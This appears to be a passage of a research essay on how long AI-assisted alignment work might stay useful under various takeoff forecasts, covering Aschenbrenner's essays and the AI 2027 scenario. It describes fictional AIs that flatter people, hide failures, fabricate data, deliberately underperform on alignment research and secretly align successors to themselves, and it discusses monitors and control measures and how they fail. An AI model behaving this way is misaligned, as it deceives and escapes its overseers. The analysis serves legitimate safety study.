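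Ho and Whitfill trust neither measure of research input much. A count of language papers misses work from other fields that language models use, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research that the company built on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress, and they have to assume that the rate stayed constant. The arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

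Even a perfect measurement of past r might not apply after full automation. Economists designed this kind of model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but full automation could increase it by factors of ten. The model also allows a huge number of researchers to make almost any amount of progress at once, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones. And it treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI, while Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

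### Do experiments need too much compute?

The derivation of r assumed that research output rises in proportion to AI labour. But AI researchers have to test their ideas on the company's fixed number of chips. If experiments are essential and the computing power for them barely grows, experiments soon limit how fast research can go. Ho and Whitfill point out that in that case there is no explosion, whatever the value of r.

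They also work out a milder case, in which extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, research output rises only with the cube root of labour, so eight times as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below that. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times.

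Scarce compute would also make the first doubling longer. If software doubles once a year and research effort then rises tenfold, the next doubling takes about five weeks, close to Davidson's "month or less". If output rises only with the cube root of labour, that doubling takes five and a half months. This may be the most important part of the dispute for the useful period, since it could make the time left after full automation several times longer.

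The weight on compute is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill infer it from how companies divide their spending, assuming competitive markets. Tadepalli used a formula from Greenblatt that raises labour to the power 0.55 instead of one-third. If that exponent applies in the same way, r has to exceed only about 1.8. Part of the published range for r is above 1.8, but the central value in Davidson and Houlden's range, 1.2, is below it.

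Ho and Whitfill think experiments could help settle the matter. Someone could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. Another experiment could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test most ideas with little compute. But researchers who relied on small runs could easily miss an algorithm like the one in Davidson's hypothetical example, which helps far more in large runs.

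They also proposed finding out how much software progress comes from better data, since a large share would make them less confident in an explosion. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes such a study. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

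This counts against an explosion by Ho and Whitfill's reasoning. Patel draws the opposite conclusion, because most of the gains in data came from better filtering and synthetic text generation. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers presumably could too. That seems right for public pre-training data, but it doesn't settle whether compute would limit progress, because testing a filter still requires training models. The study also doesn't cover the later stages of training, where companies may need specialists or data from real workplaces.

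The acceleration at Anthropic is newer evidence, but interpretations of it differ. Lifland and colleagues attribute most of it to AI, which suggests that AI labour can speed up research before chips become an overwhelming constraint. Tadepalli attributes much of it to growth in computing power for research, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. Neither interpretation shows what would happen if AI labour rose tenfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

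### Davidson's 2026 toy model

By November 2026 Davidson had a much simpler model, which Lifland and colleagues used as one of several checks on their own forecast. Davidson's model gives about a year until superintelligence if a software-only singularity (a software intelligence explosion that keeps accelerating) is possible. Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman AI researcher would then arrive sometime in 2027.

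Davidson's 2023 estimate of less than a year started at full automation. The new one-year figure starts with the AI of late 2026, which still needs people for much of the research. If the useful period has already begun, the toy model implies that it will last less than a year, since it probably ends before superintelligence. But that holds only if the explosion happens, and METR's report moved Davidson only moderately towards expecting one, so the one-year figure is not his median for the length of the period.

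### Research effort that goes to alignment

All of these models describe companies that use AI to make AI more capable. None includes a separate stock of alignment research that also grows, or a point at which people trust AI enough to rely on its results. The models would therefore forecast the same pace of progress whether the AI sabotaged alignment research or did it honestly.

In the Forethought equations, the growth rate of software is proportional to the research effort that goes into capabilities. If a company moved half of its AI workers and their computing power to alignment from the start, all the times in the table would double. At r = 2, ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 13, and alignment would have half of the company's research effort throughout. Competitors that didn't do this would still be on the faster schedule.

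The extra time would be worth much less if people could not tell good alignment research from bad. Checking also takes time. In the invented case where the first doubling takes four months, software would become more than 1.6 times as efficient while a team spent three months checking one piece of AI-written alignment research. The company might have a new model by then, and the team would have to ask whether its findings still applied.

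## What did "Situational Awareness" expect?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. Like Davidson, he expects very little time between automated AI research and superintelligence. But he reaches this conclusion by extending a few trend lines instead of simulating the economy, and he gives calendar years. In his faster scenario, AI can do an AI researcher's job in 2027, and superintelligence follows in 2028.

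Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, so he had worked towards the team's July 2027 deadline. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays. The fund gave him a financial interest in the forecast.

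### From chatbots to researchers by 2027

The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues by counting orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is about a factor of three. Computing power for training leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year since around 2010, mostly because companies kept spending more. Better algorithms had added about the same amount, so together the two trends multiply effective compute by about ten each year.

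Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner compared the improvement in ability to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected a similar rise in effective compute by the end of 2027, and therefore a similar improvement, resulting in AI that outperforms people with doctorates. His best guess for the rise was five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six. The trends in physical compute and algorithmic efficiency alone would add only four orders of magnitude in four years. The fifth seems to depend on someone building a training cluster for $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible but less certain.

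The third source of progress is what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits on how a model can use its abilities. For example, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's agent tasks. OpenAI's further training raised that to 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner thought a chatbot needed three more things to become a coworker: background knowledge about its employer, the ability to use a computer, and much more time to think. In 2024, models could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. In the board game Hex, extra thinking can substitute for extra training. He estimated that if the trade-off were similar for language models, thinking 10,000 times longer might help as much as about 1,000 times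 more training compute.

"Situational Awareness" called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, but said the error bars were large, partly because companies were running out of internet text to train on and might not find a substitute. The essay also expected growth in spending and chip performance to slow sharply in the early 2030s, so if AGI didn't arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

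### A decade of progress in a year

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* begins by estimating how many automated researchers a company could run. Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so these chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match almost 200 million people, or about 100 million if half of the chips run experiments instead. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, such as a million researchers thinking 100 times faster than a person.

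His argument works if a million times more research effort makes progress just ten times faster, which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year. He sees limited computing power for experiments, the constraint that Ho and Whitfill stress, as the main obstacle, but he thinks automated researchers could use that computing power at least ten times better. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would by itself cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

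Aschenbrenner also expects progress to keep accelerating. He estimates that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. That corresponds to an *r* of about 2, above the threshold of 1. But he counts only people, whereas Ho and Whitfill's much lower figure for OpenAI also counts computing power. He also argues that even if the acceleration died out, such a huge one-time increase in research effort could bring several orders of magnitude of progress.

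He also describes a slower path, in case the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate.

| Years | What AI can do | Effect on the pace of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Nearly replace an engineer, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times faster |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of AI research | At least 3 times faster |
| 2028–29 | All AI research | At least 10 times faster, leading to superintelligence |

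### Aligning the first automated researchers

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner's plan is for people to first align AI that is somewhat smarter than they are. If they can trust it, they then use it to work out how to align later AI systems.

Companies in 2024 mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This method stops working when people can't tell good behaviour from bad. Someone who reads a million lines of code in a language an AI invented won't know whether the code has a security hole. And an AI that learns by trial and error to make money may learn to lie and commit fraud, because these sometimes work.

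"Situational Awareness" predicts that AI will soon be harder to supervise than a merely human-level system. By the time AI matches people at the part of research it does worst, Aschenbrenner expects it to be far better than they are at coding and mathematics. He compares supervising it to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising superintelligence to a first-grader attempting the same task. For the stage before superintelligence, he proposes several methods and expects each to solve part of the problem.

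| Method | Why it might work | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human rating | Judging a paper takes hours, writing one takes months | GPT-3 could not have reliably caught GPT-4 misbehaving |
| AI assistants that help people check | An assistant can point to the one suspicious line in a million | People may not understand the idea, even with help |
| Generalisation from easy cases | A model trained to be honest where people can check may stay honest elsewhere | Researchers can't yet predict when this will happen |
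| Looking inside the model | A "lie detector" may not require understanding the whole network | Most such techniques need someone who knows the right answer |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | A scheming AI might reveal its plans | The text may become unreadable or misrepresent the real reasoning |
| Planting flaws to see if safety training removes them | Researchers find failures in the laboratory first | Some planted flaws have survived the training |

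Aschenbrenner is most hopeful about generalisation, and admits he may be biased because he helped start that line of research at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The larger model overcame some, but far from all, of its supervisor's limitations.

The second stage starts when AI research as a whole becomes automated. Millions of AIs then work on alignment while others make AI more capable. Aschenbrenner wants companies to be willing to give alignment a large fraction of their computing power, and to have very high confidence in their methods before each further order-of-magnitude advance. He isn't sure alignment research will keep up, because it has fewer clear measures of success and a race would favour capabilities. People also have to trust the AIs' findings about alignment before they know the AIs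 are aligned.

Aschenbrenner therefore wants defences that hold even if alignment fails. Companies would keep the AI on computers with no outside connection, and might use as much computing power to monitor it as to run it. They would remove biology and chemistry from its training data, and delay using reinforcement learning to train it on long tasks as long as possible. In Carlsmith's terms, these measures raise the upper edge of the sweet spot. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect them to hold against true superintelligence.

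### Why the speed worries him

Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the technical problem. He thought deep learning often generalises in the way its developers intended. He also thought there was plenty of easy research that nobody had done, and that perhaps a few dozen people were working seriously on the problem. He gave the first stage a "pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working.

The second stage frightens Aschenbrenner because companies would go, in less than a year, from AI they can supervise to AI they can't, and from harmless failures to possibly catastrophic ones. A decade's worth of new algorithms would also change the AI's design. He expected the first automated researchers to reason in readable English and superintelligence to reason internally, so partway through, companies would lose one of the best ways to catch scheming. Pachocki's 2026 warning that written reasoning was becoming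 less dependable suggests this loss began before full automation.

Alignment researchers might also have very few models to learn from. Large training runs take months, so a company might do only one or two during the intelligence explosion, each using several orders of magnitude of accumulated improvements. AI could then jump from clearly manageable to clearly unmanageable between one model and the next, with no model in between to study.

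A lead over rivals could leave more time for alignment research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment. He thinks the United States would have room to do this with a two-year lead over China, but no margin with a two-month lead. A rival could gain a lot of ground during a pause, since research running ten times faster than usual makes five years of ordinary progress in six months. He has little hope for a treaty, because any country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months.

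### The useful period this implies

Aschenbrenner never says when AI could first defeat human control, so the length of the useful period is an inference. If the period starts when AI can do all AI research and ends before AI is vastly superhuman, it lasts less than a year in his main forecast. He also considers a few months or a few years possible.

Five orders of magnitude in a year is one about every ten weeks. If AI stayed manageable for the first two, a number chosen only for illustration, the period would last about five months. Companies would also have only about ten weeks to reach the very high confidence that Aschenbrenner wants before each step.

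On its slower path, "Situational Awareness" expects AI that can almost do an engineer's work in 2026–27 and superintelligence in 2028–29. That leaves at most about two years, more than on the faster path, though AI would speed up work only modestly in the first year.

### Objections to the forecast

Much of the forecast depends on the comparison with students, which is used to infer that 100,000 times more effective compute would produce an AI researcher. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that high-school students can do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, such as driving a car. Few students, on the other hand, could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is flawed. His own estimate that GPT-4 could think coherently for a few minutes also counts against it, since a student who could never think for longer than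 that would struggle to finish high school.

If AI's abilities are this uneven, it may be useful for parts of alignment research long before it can do the whole job, which would lengthen the useful period. But the first AI that can do the whole job will then be far better than people in its strongest areas, and harder to supervise.

Another weakness of counting orders of magnitude is that it measures the inputs to a model, so forecasters must still judge what the model will be able to do. Unhobbling can't be measured in orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner can only guess that it matters about as much as the other two trends. Two people could accept all his numbers and still disagree by years about when AI will do research. Davidson dealt with this uncertainty by trying a wide range of training requirements, whereas Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the analogy with students.

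Kannegieter also argued that language models can't reason. His evidence included a puzzle test on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. This objection now looks weak, because OpenAI's agents were completing some multi-day research tasks by September 2026. His argument about the data shortage was better, because Aschenbrenner offered little beyond industry insiders' confidence that companies would find a way around it. But Patel and Han's study suggests that companies did find a way, at least for a while.

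His point about fabricated results still holds to some extent. An AI researcher that occasionally makes up results and then builds on them can ruin a whole project. This would be especially damaging in alignment research, where people have fewer reliable ways to check the answer.

### The record so far

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that effective compute has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Investment has exceeded his projections. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at more than $700 billion in 2026, up from about $437 billion in 2025.

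AI revenue has lagged behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, which had it reaching a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) found at most $60 billion in March. (Harris had Claude do the checking, and the scorecard also relied heavily on it, so both sets of grades are rough.) The scorecard gives about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic that spring. Anthropic's figure has since reportedly passed $65 billion (Keel Infrastructure, *AI's $3 Trillion Bet Hits a Grid and Political Wall*). If OpenAI's hasn't fallen, the two companies together are at about $90 billion, so Aschenbrenner may have been wrong by only a few months.

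His forecast that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 also looks good. The scorecard cites GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on a knowledge-work benchmark and Claude Fable 5's 80% on a hard programming benchmark. The scorecard leaves open his forecast of an AI researcher in 2027, because as of mid-2026 nobody had demonstrated AI doing research autonomously from start to finish. OpenAI's intern doesn't settle the question either, because it needs human direction.

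The slower path has been accurate so far. In it, AI speeds up work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27, and Lifland and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic. Aschenbrenner also doubted that companies would be ready to contain their AI, and the trouble OpenAI had with its own agents in July 2026 supports his doubt.

"Situational Awareness" overestimated how well companies could protect a lead. It expected freely downloadable models to fall behind as companies kept their algorithms secret, but the scorecard puts China's DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max only three to six months behind the best proprietary models. A commenter replied that these models were still far behind. A rival would also need enough chips to run its own intelligence explosion. Still, if the lead is only three to six months, a six-month pause would erase it.

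## How much time does the AI 2027 scenario give alignment work?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, only a few months ahead of its competitors, until it has to decide whether to slow down. The company automates all its coding in March 2027, and in September it finds signs that its newest AI is sabotaging alignment research. If those two events mark the start and end of the useful period, it lasts about six months. *AI 2027* doesn't date the period, so this length is an inference from the story.

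The company is OpenBrain, and its main foreign rival is China's DeepCent. The table follows OpenBrain's models up to the ending in which the company keeps racing.

| Model | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | How far it is aligned | How well people can check its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5 times faster, later 2 | Flatters people and sometimes hides failures | Fairly well, because it needs close management |
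| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned | Each researcher manages a team of copies |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 by June and 25 by August | Misaligned, but not scheming | A day of its work takes people several days to check |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 times | Scheming | People can barely follow it |
| Agent-5, November 2027 | About 250 times | Loyal to Agent-4 | People can read its code but not understand it |

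Agent-5's multiplier comes from the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with the scenario. A multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster, because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

### Agent-1 and Agent-2

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to follow a written list of goals and rules, and its safety team then tries to find out whether the training worked. Agent-1 might value honesty, or it might only have learned to be honest where testers can check. Nobody can yet read a model's aims from inside its network, which is what the team would need to do to settle the question, so it looks for cases where Agent-1 breaks the rules. The team finds that Agent-1 often flatters people and, in a few staged tests, tries to hide its failures.

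By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study. The safety team's tests suggest that if Agent-2 escaped, it might well be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers and copying itself, but they don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and uses it mainly to build a better one. Of the 200 OpenBrain researchers who know what Agent-2 can do, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment.

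The Agent-2 period may be the best time for AI-assisted alignment research in the scenario. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, is mostly aligned, and still reasons in text that people can read. But Agent-3 replaces it after two months. China steals Agent-2 in February, which leaves OpenBrain with a much smaller lead when it later needs to slow down.

### Aligning Agent-3

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The first lets an AI pass its internal state back to itself instead of writing its thoughts down. One token of text carries about 17 bits of information, and the new channel can carry more than 1,000 times as much. The AI thinks better, but people can no longer read its reasoning. The second is a training loop in which the AI uses a lot of computing power to solve a problem, a new version learns to reach the same answer with less,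 and the process repeats.

In the scenario, Agent-3 codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments need computing power and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which ones to run.

OpenBrain follows OpenAI's 2023 plan, so it has to align Agent-3, check that this worked, and then use Agent-3 to align the next model. The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it aims for results that look good to OpenBrain, whether or not they are good. The check is inconclusive, because a well-aligned AI would behave the same way as one waiting for a chance to act against OpenBrain. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to align its successor anyway.

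The safety team has several ways of testing Agent-3 in April:

- It gives Agent-3 the same task twice, erasing its memory in between and describing the task differently. If the answers don't match, a person investigates.
- It deliberately trains some models to be misaligned. They pretend to be aligned during training and misbehave afterwards, so existing methods can't fix the worst cases.
- Agent-2 monitors Agent-3's output, since people can read only a small part of it. Agent-2 would notice an obvious back door in a piece of code.
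- Staged temptations give Agent-3 a chance to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. By now it is clever enough to suspect them.

Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. These incidents become rarer as training continues, either because Agent-3 has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, where people can check the answers. If someone asks whether current alignment methods will work for superintelligence, it mentions some theoretical concerns and says that things are going well so far, which is what OpenBrain's staff already think. That makes it a poor adviser on alignment, where people can't check its answers and most need them to be honest.

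By June most of OpenBrain's people can no longer contribute. The best researchers still help choose experiments, but they wake each morning to a week's worth of progress.

### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and OpenBrain trains it mostly by rewarding success on long, difficult tasks. Agent-3 helps supervise the training but can't understand Agent-4's internal reasoning. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks, advance AI and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed.

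Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed rather than trying to escape, because it expects to design Agent-5 and intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. Most alignment research doesn't threaten this plan, so Agent-4 underperforms only on the small part that might solve alignment or expose its scheming. A company in this position could see a huge increase in alignment research and still get almost none of the results it needs.

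OpenBrain becomes suspicious when random noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, unless the model has been deliberately underperforming and the noise disrupts this. Probes also detect Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. OpenBrain already knows from the deliberately misaligned models that its training wouldn't remove such aims.

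This evidence isn't proof, because the probes often give false alarms and the deliberately misaligned models only show what could happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that a real company would miss the scheming altogether, in which case the useful period would end without anyone noticing.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. But DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's warning to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's leaders. The committee votes six to four, and the scenario has a separate ending for each possible outcome.

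### If OpenBrain races on

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. The company has about ten alignment researchers with full access, plus many copies of Agent-3 that can run experiments quickly but can't be trusted to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. In November 2027 Agent-4 produces Agent-5, and within weeks powerful officials rely on Agent-5's advice. December is probably the last month when people could still have kept control, though the AIs wait until 2030 to kill almost everyone.

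AI therefore stops being useful for the most important alignment research about three months before people lose the ability to stop it. OpenBrain can use those months only if it discovers the sabotage and acts.

### If OpenBrain slows down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about its earlier research, and the answers contradict each other. They also train a lie detector on lies they have already caught. They discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read a neural network's internals, and has hidden this so that it can use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds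 a new series of models.

| Model | Ready by | Algorithmic progress | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | November 2027 | 20 times faster | Misaligned, but people can read its reasoning |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70 times | Aligned, and people can read its reasoning |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Safer-2 can follow its reasoning, but people can't |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Superintelligent, and aligned as far as anyone can tell |

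(The figure for Safer-2 is an inference, because the authors say only that it performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October.)

The decisive work happens between Safer-1 and Safer-2. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 much like Agent-4, so it has similar faults, but it must reason in English. OpenBrain also doesn't train these written thoughts to look nice, so people would notice any serious plotting. Researchers then try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts to see what goals they have learned, and adjust the methods. One possible change is to spend 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

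In the scenario, AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, while people read the results and argue about them. Safer-2 is ready about three months after the vote, and hundreds of researchers join for the last month. AI 2027 estimates that without AI, the work would have taken hundreds of top researchers many years.

This is the most successful use of the useful period in either ending, but OpenBrain gives up its lead to achieve it. Agent-4 was speeding up research 70-fold by October, while Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold. The US government makes up for this by closing rival American projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain also takes a serious risk by using Agent-4 to help train Safer-1. AIs write most of the safety case for Safer-4, so if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will know until it is too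 late.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic because rivals would have to wait. The three months therefore seem to reflect how long OpenBrain could slow down given its rivals, more than any estimate of how long alignment takes.

### How the takeoff forecast turns years into months

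Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI would cut the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher from about four years to 0.3 years. For each gap between milestones, they divide the time people alone would need, with no extra computing power, by a multiplier that rises during the gap.

The four-year figure comes from weighing these cases:

| What the coder still lacks | Chance | Time needed by people alone |
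|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills it can learn without extra computing power | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that take more computing power to learn | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

Leaving out the first case, they give an 80% chance that the true figure is between 1.5 and 10 years.

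AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 5 when the gap begins. A superhuman coder makes writing code almost instant, but people still have to wait for experiments and decide which to run. The coder helps mainly by letting a company concentrate its chips on the most urgent project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs early. The estimated gains multiply to 5.8, which AI 2027 rounds down to 5.

AI 2027 uses a multiplier of 25 for the end of the gap. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. AI 2027 estimates that this would cut their progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so the speedup is about 7 (30 × 0.22). It triples this because there are also 30 times as many researchers, and multiplies by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best. It then roughly halves the result because copies of one AI share its blind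 spots, which gives about 26.

Dividing four years by 5 gives almost ten months, and dividing by 25 gives about two. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, the answer is in between:

time = (4 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

That is just under five months. The 15% chance that there is no gap at all brings the median down to about 0.3 years.

The later gaps are much wider. At the medians, people alone would need another 19 years to reach an AI far better than the best researchers, and then 95 years to reach superintelligence. With AI speeding up research by a multiplier that rises to 250 and then 2,000, the two steps would take about four months and two months.

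The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The 22% comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, which AI 2027 adjusted downwards because companies' own experiments need more computing power. AI 2027 also tried estimating the second multiplier by listing separate gains, as it had for the first, but rejected the result of 417 as too high. It acknowledges that this casts some doubt on the 5 as well. The estimate of 95 years has an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second a full year, which would leave more time for alignment work.

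### Why alignment may not get those years

All of these calculations are about capabilities. If each multiplier in the scenario holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes almost five years' worth of algorithmic progress between March and August 2027. Alignment research progresses much less in the same six months. OpenBrain has trained Agent-3 on a great deal of capabilities research and hardly any alignment research. It is also harder to train a model to do alignment research, because success is harder to recognise. Agent-3 has also picked up the company's optimism, so it is unlikely to tell OpenBrain that its methods are failing.

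People also have to check Agent-3's work. If one day of it takes them three days to check, six months of it will take them a year and a half.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a similar objection to the takeoff forecast as a whole. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how fast the whole can go. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast.

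Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments, so the same amount of slow work produces more progress. They add that, by their definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do everything a company's human researchers do, which leaves no research task for people. Both replies are reasonable for capabilities research. In alignment, though, people can't rely on an AI's judgment until they have reason to trust it, so people must do some of the checking however capable the AI is. Better choices of experiments would still help, because people would spend their time checking more important results.

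AI 2027 has no alignment forecast to accompany its takeoff forecast. Its capability dates are based on rough calculations, but its alignment outcomes rest on the authors' judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out on a whiteboard what goals each model would have, and that misalignment was roughly their median view before they started. He is confused about how likely alignment is to go well. A proper forecasting model would need to estimate which goals a given training process tends to produce, and he doesn't know how to do that.

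### Could AIs align their successors?

People fail to align Agent-4, but Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to itself on the first attempt. In the August 2026 interview, AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why alignment should be so much easier for an AI. Lifland agreed that if it is hard for people, it is probably somewhat hard for AIs too. He recalled that Agent-4 holds back some capabilities research to give itself more time. But his main explanation was that Agent-4 puts far more thought into the problem than people did, which he guessed was at least 1,000 times as much after adjusting for quality.

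Lifland was less sure of the other explanations. An AI might only have to pass on goals it already has, whereas people have to give an AI goals that it lacks. An AI that changed itself gradually could also check at each step that its goals had stayed the same. Filan pointed out that developers usually train a bigger model from scratch, which would rule out such gradual checks. In the scenario, however, Agent-4 makes Agent-5 largely by rewriting its own circuits, so it might be able to check its goals along the way.

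The useful period depends on which explanation is right. If the explanation is effort, trustworthy AIs could put in the same effort for people, as they do in the slowdown ending. If Agent-4's advantage is that it can copy its own goals, people can't benefit from it. If AIs can't align their successors either, a misaligned AI has a reason to slow down capabilities research, which would lengthen the period, but it also has a reason to escape early. Lifland thinks this is the strongest case for escaping, since an AI that expects its successor to have other goals gains little by staying.

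### How likely the authors thought this was

AI 2027 depicts a somewhat faster timeline than its authors expected, because it uses their most likely year, 2027, rather than their median. Lifland told AXRP that at publication his median for artificial general intelligence was about 2031 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

Six months is probably shorter than the AI 2027 team's own median forecasts implied, because later starts tend to come with slower takeoffs. The team thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story, which would make the period last from about five weeks to two and a half years.

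### Criticism of the 2027 start date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) makes the case for a superhuman coder by March 2027. Its simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do, until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep growing exponentially, a 45% chance that it would grow faster than that, and a 10% chance that it would grow more slowly.

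The blogger titotal criticised the faster option, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A small change to this assumption has a very large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35, compared with 40 and 80 months if the doubling time stays the same. After 40 months the horizon is infinite. With a curve like this, the length of the task the superhuman coder has to complete hardly matters, so the forecast depends mostly on a choice of curve that past data can't settle.

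Lifland defends the assumption that AI time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. He expects AI to become better than people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. This is a good argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that this will happen by 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the exact shape of the curve is very hard to set.

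He accepted some of titotal's other points and changed the model in response. He disagreed with titotal about whether such forecasts are worth making, and he credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. In May 2025 he updated the forecast after feedback, which moved his dates somewhat later but still left a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. The team's replacement model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original, largely because the team assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

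## When do Redwood Research authors expect AI to speed up research, and to stop being trustworthy?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated in early 2025 that AI capable of taking over would arrive a median of two years after AI that helps a company as much as making its researchers work ten times faster. He has revised his dates several times since.

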